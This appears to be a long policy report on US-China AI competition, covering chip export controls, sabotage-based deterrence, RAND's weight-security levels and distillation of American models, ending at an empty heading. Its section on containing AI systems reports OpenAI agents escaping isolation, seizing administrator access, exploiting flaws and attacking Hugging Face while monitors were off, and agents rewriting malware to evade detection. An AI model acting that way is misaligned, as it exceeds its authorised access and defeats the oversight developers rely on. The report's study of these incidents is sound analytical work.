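Frontier training depends on a few scarce inputs. The smallest sufficient coalition is the smallest group of countries that could use its control over those inputs to keep everyone else below the level of capability that worries the group. MIRI describes most of the supply chain in a defence of its proposed halt. David Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, adds that Dutch and Japanese companies sell China much of its other chip-making equipment.

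| Input | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for AI chips | Nvidia and other US companies | United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Other chip-making equipment | Several companies | United States, Japan, Netherlands |

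These countries could stop most of the world from training frontier models by refusing to sell or rent out the chips, but not China, which already has too many. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, which puts the total near two million. A twentieth of that total could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, three times the threshold in Biden's executive order, which is the highest of the thresholds compared earlier.

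MIRI argues that a non-proliferation agreement can work without universal membership, though its proposal has China helping to lead the coalition. Monitoring members' chips would also stop outsiders from renting them for banned work, and members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would bar their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, a rule meant to stop researchers from moving abroad to continue it.

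MIRI also expects outsiders' chips to wear out, but continued research could more than offset the loss. For example, if a tenth of an outsider's chips failed each year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, what the remaining chips could achieve would still grow 2.7-fold a year. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to get that far.

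Its historical examples are less reassuring. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Saboteurs have repeatedly damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran was far weaker than the countries trying to stop it. The most dangerous outsider might be a former member. MIRI's draft gives a departing country 12 months to help disable its chip clusters, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do that.

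### What would make an outsider join

Suppose an outsider's own project succeeds with probability p, success is worth G to the outsider, and staying out brings penalties of C. If joining is worth R, the outsider joins only when R is greater than pG − C. If G is 100 points, p is 30% and there are no penalties, joining has to be worth more than 30 points. A coalition can offer more for joining, penalize staying out, or make the outsider's project less likely to succeed.

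Making the project less likely to succeed doesn't always make the outsider more likely to join. Suppose a chip ban halves p, the project's chance of success, to 15%, so that staying out is worth 15. The outsider joins if the coalition would lift the ban for a new member and joining with chips is worth 20. It stays out if the ban would continue and joining without chips is worth 10.

### Rewards for joining

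MIRI recommends rewarding members by letting them use the coalition's data centres for beneficial work, while inspectors watch what they run. Richer members would also help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring. This should appeal to a small country that was never going to train a frontier model, since it would give up little and get computing power it couldn't otherwise afford.

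China's response to an offer of American chips suggests that it would be harder to please. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The terms that followed were testing in the US before export, a limit of half of Nvidia's American sales, and a 25% tariff (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but their government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. By April, according to Feith, China had received none.

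Chinese companies' orders show that they wanted the chips, although The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that China didn't. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to make those companies depend on Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, while others were waiting for better American chips or already getting them by other routes. Esposito and Sergi also mention worries about Nvidia's ability to track its hardware. Supervised compute would increase that worry, because the supervision that makes it safe to offer also lets the coalition spy on a member or cut it off.

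These were commercial sales with no safety agreement attached, so they don't show what Beijing would do if offered chips as part of one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes selling China chips whose quality depends on what its own factories can make, so that the US keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. A government could turn this into a reward by selling China more chips if it accepted limits. But the number of chips matters as well as their quality. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so two million of them would have roughly doubled China's computing power, worth about three months of progress on IFP's figures.

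### Threatening to throttle China

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be prepared to threaten to hold back Chinese AI development in order to get a deal that binds both countries. The US wouldn't have to carry out the threat if it worked.

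One anecdote supports the premise. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. But one remark doesn't establish a government's policy. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares more about using AI than about being first, it might tolerate second place for a long time.

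The effect on the American lead depends on the kind of limit. If both countries agreed to work at half speed, the gap in capability would stay the same but take twice as long to cross, so a seven-month American lead would become a 14-month one. If they agreed on a ceiling that neither could pass, China would reach it seven months after the US and the two would be level. A ceiling therefore satisfies Goldstein and Salib's premise, while an equal slowdown makes China's position worse. But a ceiling would also end the US lead, which Trump and Amodei both want to keep.

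A threat to throttle works only if throttling would hurt, and the new controls of November 2026 showed that it can. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, led by Alibaba. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing needs to stop the spiral of controls and so has a reason to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team.

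China can also restrict exports, since it is a major source of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Chinese retaliation made Trump back down in the 2025 trade war. His administration also shelved a rule extending its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. China's leaders have good reason to think the US would give way again.

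The US government would also have to want the deal. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statement committed him to very little, but China can't get relief from American pressure by agreeing to slow down if the American president isn't asking it to.

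### What export controls have achieved

A government can try to keep chips from an outsider instead of using them to bargain. The US has limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, argues that the controls work where they target something China can't replace. The clearest case is ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands, coordinating with the US, has kept out of China since 2019.

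| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Power of Nvidia's leading AI chips compared with Huawei's best | 5 to 8 times; possibly 17 times by 2027 | Feith |
| Huawei's AI computing output as a share of US output, 2026 | About 1% to 2% | Feith, citing IFP |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Anthropic's *2028* (2026) |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Feith, citing Epoch AI |
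| Share of China's AI computing power rented abroad, before November 2026 | About two-fifths | ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* |

The controls have kept China from making many good chips of its own, but they have been much less effective at keeping it from using American ones. American policy allowed some of that use. The administration banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. When it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025, it apparently also let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwells, for about a year. American chip companies had little reason to object. Lawfare notes that Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of 2022 sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

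In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries (BIS 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce normally handles export controls.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an American rule now requires a foreign data centre to get a licence before it uses covered chips to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share a workload count as one. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the limit equals about 800 H100s. A company with that many could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but today's frontier models need far more. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though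 many American buyers are exempt, and tightens limits on what Chinese chip designers can have TSMC make.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so its results are still uncertain. McGuire's main criticism is that it doesn't apply inside the United States. He expects Chinese companies to move their rented computing from Malaysia to northern Virginia until Commerce closes that gap. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services.

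The administration has also applied export controls to a model. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, within a day of receiving a private letter from the Commerce Department. The letter restricted foreigners' access to the model, even inside the United States. The government can evidently cut off access to a model quickly, but in this case Americans lost access too.

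Critics have long said that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that the controls are why it is struggling in AI chips. Huawei's output supports him so far. But Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips, and *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, argues that renting drew their business away from Chinese factories. If so, the new rule will send some of that business back to those factories.

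### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two ways the AI competition between the US and China could turn out. In the first, the US closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, and the US has more leverage to get China to cooperate on safety.

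In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may benefit more from AI because its economy and army adopt it faster. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. This is consistent with the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger.

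IFP's rule that each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months makes it possible to check whether the 12 to 24 months are realistic:

| US computing power compared with China's | Lead if copying stops | Lead if copying recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 1, an estimate Anthropic cites for the US and China under stricter controls | 11 months | 6 months |
| 16 to 1, IFP's estimate for the leading developers | 13 months | 6.5 months |
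| 27 to 1, the same if China loses all its rented chips | 15 months | 8 months |
| 43 to 1 or 111 to 1, the range if each country had only its 2026 output | 18 or 22 months | 9 or 11 months |

The ratios count different things, and the last row ignores the chips China already has, but none of them produces a 12-month lead if copying continues at its present rate. Taking away China's rented chips adds only about two and a half months to the lead if copying stops, and about half that if it doesn't. Anthropic's first scenario therefore depends as much on preventing distillation as on controlling chips, unless automated research lets the leader pull away.

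Distillation will be hard to stop completely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a customer who uses Claude for programming still sees which files it edits and which tests it runs, even though Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning. A rival can train a model on those actions.

A longer lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. American developers don't slow down in either of Anthropic's scenarios, and in the first their lead is still growing in 2028. Amodei called for pacing four months after Anthropic published the scenarios. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a reason to want the promise to slow down put in writing.

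### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that can't persuade a rival to join an agreement or keep chips from it could threaten to wreck the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

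Under their proposal, if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin by secretly interfering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The arrangement needs no treaty and very little trust, but it could also back up a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar series of steps, from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling the hardware.

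Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. To stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI, a state has to act before the rival succeeds, on evidence that may be very poor. A company training its next commercial model and a government seeking dominance would use the same chips in the same buildings. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information.

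If real bids are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies notice 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the months without one. Only about 14% of alarms would then be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary research programme, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

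The target also has to understand the attack as a limited warning. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese participants thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. The exercise did not involve AI, but if one side can mistake a withdrawal for preparation for combat, it can easily mistake a limited cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war.

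The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that uncertainty about who is close to a decisive advantage could prompt attacks on data centres. Sabotage may also achieve less than planners hope, because it can destroy chips but researchers would keep their knowledge and probably copies of the weights. MIRI adds that states may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop a forbidden project.

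The threat of sabotage is most believable against a huge, obvious cluster of chips built for one training run. It is much weaker against research spread over many sites, and a government that feared it would have a reason to spread its research out.

### Does denial rule out a deal?

Denial can give American developers time to be careful, but it may also convince China that the US will never offer it a fair agreement. The Cairo Review's essay argues that American controls have blocked progress on an international safety regime, and that such a regime can't work without China.

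"Blocked" is too strong, because after the October 2022 export controls, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva, and Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen summit between Trump and Xi took place within days of the November rule. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, yet Beijing's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents also reached their understanding on military AI there.

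However, none of those promises required China to give up any capability, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a burdensome limit from a country that was restricting its chips. The pressure may also direct negotiations towards the wrong subject, because Beijing most wants an end to new controls and can offer Washington minerals and trade in return without discussing how fast anyone trains models.

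Anthropic thinks talks about safety go best when the US has a large lead. Similarly, Chris McGuire thinks China is less cooperative because it believes it can catch up. But a country far behind may also suspect that an agreement would keep it there, as Goldstein and Salib assume. A large lead could therefore make China more willing to negotiate but less willing to accept a freeze.

The US could reduce this conflict by saying in advance which controls it would relax and what China would have to do about AI safety in return. China would then gain something by joining. The announcement of the November rule doesn't connect the controls with safety. The promise would also need to hold if political attitudes in Washington changed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls, with a mixture more likely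 than either.

Congress may settle part of the question. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would prohibit sales to China of any chip more powerful than the H200 and give both chambers 30 days to block other licences for advanced AI chips. This would make it harder for a president to relax the controls in exchange for concessions on soybeans or minerals. It would also prevent a president from offering China the best American chips in return for a slowdown, unless Congress changed the law.

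## What prioritising security means in practice

People use "AI security" to describe three different jobs. First, developers protect their models by keeping outsiders from stealing the weights, learning their research secrets or copying a model's abilities through its answers. Chip controls don't replace this protection, because they make it harder to train a model but can't stop anyone from copying an existing one. Second, developers contain their models by keeping their own AI systems from doing things nobody authorised. Third, governments, companies and programmers harden society by repairing the software and infrastructure that AI-enabled attackers would target.

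A developer can do one of these jobs well and another badly. OpenAI's weights could have been secure in July 2026 even while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, and protecting those weights better would not have fixed outdated software in hospitals.

Military superiority is a different aim from security. A country has it when its forces can defeat a rival's, and may use AI to attack as well as to defend. Guarding a model doesn't make an army stronger, though it can keep a rival's army from using the model. The two aims can also conflict. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software can report it, which makes all its users safer, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers.

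### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation on how to protect frontier models from theft. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in armed, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five kinds of attacker. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes the defences needed against one kind of attacker.

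The researchers focused on weights because a thief who has them gets the result of all the developer's spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand word fragments. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because they take up terabytes of storage and few employees need to read them directly.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
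|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Two-step login, limits on access, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
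| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight layers |

Limits on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model through a connection that carries only 100 kilobytes per second would take almost four months, yet the same connection can deliver roughly 17,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others said it would either fail or severely disrupt legitimate work.

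They largely agreed about confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory even while using them, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. In mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for commercial use with frontier models.

Extra layers matter because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, it gets through two layers 4% of the time, four 0.16% of the time and eight about once in 390,000 attempts. But an attacker can bypass all of these layers if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

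The experts agreed on most of the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others doubted that any defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### What protection costs

RAND expects the cost and effort to rise significantly with each level. At the top level, the costs include things few software companies pay for, such as custom hardware, redesigned data centres, bodyguards for key staff and specialists who have dealt with foreign intelligence agencies.

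Slower research may matter more to a developer in a race. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, though researchers in many teams work with the weights. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a model that customers were using. Anthropic has already delayed its next training run, partly to protect its weights better.

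Suppose strict security slows a developer's research by 10%, a loss of about 1.2 months of progress a year. If the developer is seven months ahead of a rival and a theft of its model would wipe out that lead, the measures are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of a theft by at least 17 percentage points a year. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else if criminals or a hostile government get the model. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

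### How well developers protect their models

The security level each AI developer has reached is "not publicly stated anywhere", according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2.

When Anthropic introduced its level 3 protections in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. It designed them to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, a goal that roughly corresponds to SL3.

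The evidence about OpenAI is less reassuring. In July its own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An outside attacker with the same access might not have reached any weights, but would have got past several defences. Together, the evidence puts the leading developers around the middle of the scale at best and doesn't support a claim by either company to have reached SL4.

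In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, while SL5 requires other copies of the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND recommends developing devices that would hold the weights and allow only a few fixed operations, like the tamper-resistant hardware banks use to hold encryption keys.

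Some of this work would take years, so a developer can't wait until it has a dangerous model to start. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, therefore proposes a national programme to reach the top level. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres, which give engineers something more specific to build to than RAND's list.

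Research secrets need separate protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes another five-level scale. A developer can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and someone can reveal one in a short conversation. RAND calls such insights "far harder to contain" than weights. Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, a rival could still learn a good deal from the developer's former staff.

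### Known thefts

RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The two models were Meta's first Llama model, in March 2023, and a Mistral model, in January 2024. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders they trusted, so neither leak required a break-in. Meta had shared Llama with approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers released Mistral's model.

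Thieves have also taken research secrets. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI message forum in 2023 and copied discussions of the company's technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

The short list of public cases offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The most skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years.

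### Distillation on an industrial scale

There is much more public evidence of distillation, though most of it comes from one victim. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and the model's answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed on 10 September with much larger numbers:

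| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
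| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total, but they don't show that copying grew twelvefold, because Anthropic counted over different periods and may have become better at spotting the traffic. In June, for instance, it told two US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April and June through about 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Its September figure for May to July was five times as high.

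Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. This exposed the customers too, since the requests DeepSeek passed on included working passwords for a Russian government database.

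Only Anthropic can see its full records, so outsiders can't check the counts. US agencies have backed its general accusation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. The list included StepFun and every company in the table except Xiaomi. China's commerce ministry says the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

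The legal position is less clear than the word "theft" suggests. LawAI, a research institute, doubts that American trade-secret law covers mass distillation, because a distiller mostly receives the same kind of answers as any paying customer. It thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, but says there is no evidence of this. Anthropic's September report claims that several companies did obtain such reasoning, so a court might now see the matter differently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

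### How well the defences work

A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model because it shows how the model reached its answer. Developers have become more careful with it. Google used to show users its Gemini models' reasoning but later hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by an AI researcher.

Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning and has made it harder to extract the original. It uses programs called classifiers to flag traffic that resembles distillation. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together, and it may ask users it suspects to prove their identity. The company shares some of what it learns with other developers and cloud providers.

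Anthropic claims, based on early evidence, that these measures cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk reports this alongside a figure from OpenAI, whose testers now recover hidden reasoning in fewer than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Both companies were assessing their own defences, and OpenAI's figure covers only hidden reasoning.

Even a cut of this size may leave a distiller with enough exchanges to train a model effectively. Removing 90% of the exchanges in the September disclosure would leave 19 million, more than Anthropic reported in February for three companies combined. Removing 99% would leave about two million. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

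Distillers are also likely to adapt. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's February disclosure. Companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, so they don't always need their own accounts. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) was already pessimistic in July about stopping distillation.

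Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these because they considered them less well protected. A developer that improves its defences may therefore push copiers towards its rivals, and a copier needs only one good model with weak protection.

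The surest defence against distillation is not to sell access to a model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a company that withheld all its best models would lose most of the income that pays for training.

The defences also affect ordinary users, because Anthropic has to watch how people use Claude to recognise copying. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* says the company blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. In March the company secretly began checking for signs of Chinese users, such as their time zone, and stopped after a researcher discovered the practice and others criticised it.

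### Keeping AI systems within bounds

RAND's security levels assume that people are trying to steal the model weights. In the 2026 incidents, the intruders were the developer's own models, but OpenAI's agents collected exposed passwords and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and RAND had listed both as ways to attack a developer. Some of the same defences therefore help contain models, especially giving each user or program only the access it needs and assuming that any single barrier may fail.

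A capable agent is harder to manage than a disloyal employee in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Copies may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents found ways to do when they should have been isolated. Staff can't read everything that so many agents write, so developers depend on automatic monitors. OpenAI had switched these off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

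After the incidents, developers began to treat the test environment as something that could fail. OpenAI had agents attack its own research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found, while Anthropic moved staff to security work and brought in outside evaluators.

These changes are sensible, but repairs alone are weak evidence that containment works. OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, yet another model got limited access to the internet in September. Stronger evidence would be a long period in which outside testers tried hard to get agents out and failed. By early December, only a couple of months had passed since the companies' latest repairs.

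### Hardening everyone else's software

Even if every American developer protected and contained its models perfectly, people would still use AI to attack others. Anthropic found a group it links to Russian espionage using Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attacks like these used to require a skilled team, but defenders now have to expect them from individuals too.

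President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was the US government's main response in the first half of the year. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises its terms:

- Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. The director of the NSA leads the work of deciding which models qualify.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps to distribute repairs.
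- Federal agencies receive binding instructions on protecting their systems. The government also looks for ways to give states and operators of critical infrastructure access to AI-based defences.
- The government hires more cybersecurity specialists, and prosecutors give priority to crimes in which somebody uses AI to break into computers.

The order creates no licence or compulsory test, so a developer can release a model without showing it to anyone. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review instead of 30. Trump had refused to sign a previous version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

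Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but worried about how much it leaves to the NSA's director. He feared that the government could use the process against companies it has disputes with, such as Anthropic. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. The clearinghouse reduces this problem somewhat by putting the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs. But the administration has kept its arrangement with developers secret, so outsiders can't tell how many models it has reviewed or what it did with the results.

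Anthropic had already begun to give defenders a head start. When it announced Mythos in April, it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve soon called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about what the model could do. On 2 June Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access.

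The early results are promising but limited. Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In September, Anthropic reported that none of the malicious hacking it had detected involved Mythos or Fable. Both findings come from the company itself, and the number of flaws found matters less than the number repaired.

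Owners are often slow to install software fixes. RAND describes how hackers broke into LastPass, which stores people's passwords, through a flaw in software an employee used at home. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. When RAND was writing, automatic scans found known weaknesses or other security problems on about 40% of websites. A model that finds flaws faster helps only if owners also install the fixes faster.

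Defenders may not have long to prepare. In 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. If trusted defenders get a model two months before its public release, they have roughly six to nine months before anyone can download something comparable. The 30 days in Trump's order would give the government five to eight months. A large bank can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital that is two years behind on its updates probably can't, and it is less likely to be among the trusted partners.

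Restricted release may also spread beyond hacking. In biology, someone developing a medicine and someone making a poison can ask the same question, and Anthropic says a classifier can't reliably tell them apart. It concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

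## Whether security can take the place of agreement

A developer that wants to guard its weights better doesn't have to persuade China, wait for Congress or trust a competitor. This makes security attractive to anyone who doubts that governments or companies will agree on pacing in time. The argument for relying on security instead has five premises:

1. A developer can invest in security without anyone else's consent.
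2. It has good reasons of its own to do so.
3. Security keeps outsiders from copying the best models.
4. Outsiders that can't copy stay behind, so the leader keeps its lead.
5. The leader can spend that lead on making its models safe.

If all five are true, security gives developers the extra time for safety work that an agreement would, and nobody has to inspect a rival.

The list is a reconstruction, since no well-known writer defends every premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closest in "Lock Down the Labs", a section of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that American companies were failing to protect either their model weights or their methods, and that the US would lose a lead it needed for safety as well as defence. A lead of one or two years would let developers take perhaps six extra months at a critical moment to work on alignment, while a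 lead of one or two months would force them to keep racing without a pause. But Aschenbrenner didn't think companies would protect themselves well enough voluntarily, or could do so without the government.

Later writers mostly combine security with other measures. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, examines how the US could set up and secure a national project. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei as wanting democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", but he also wants them to slow down. IFP recommends talks with China, work on verification, and common guidelines for protecting weights, which the government would try out in its own facility. David Sacks comes closest to the premise about self-interest when he claims that liability and customers already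 give companies reason to be careful.

### What a developer can do alone

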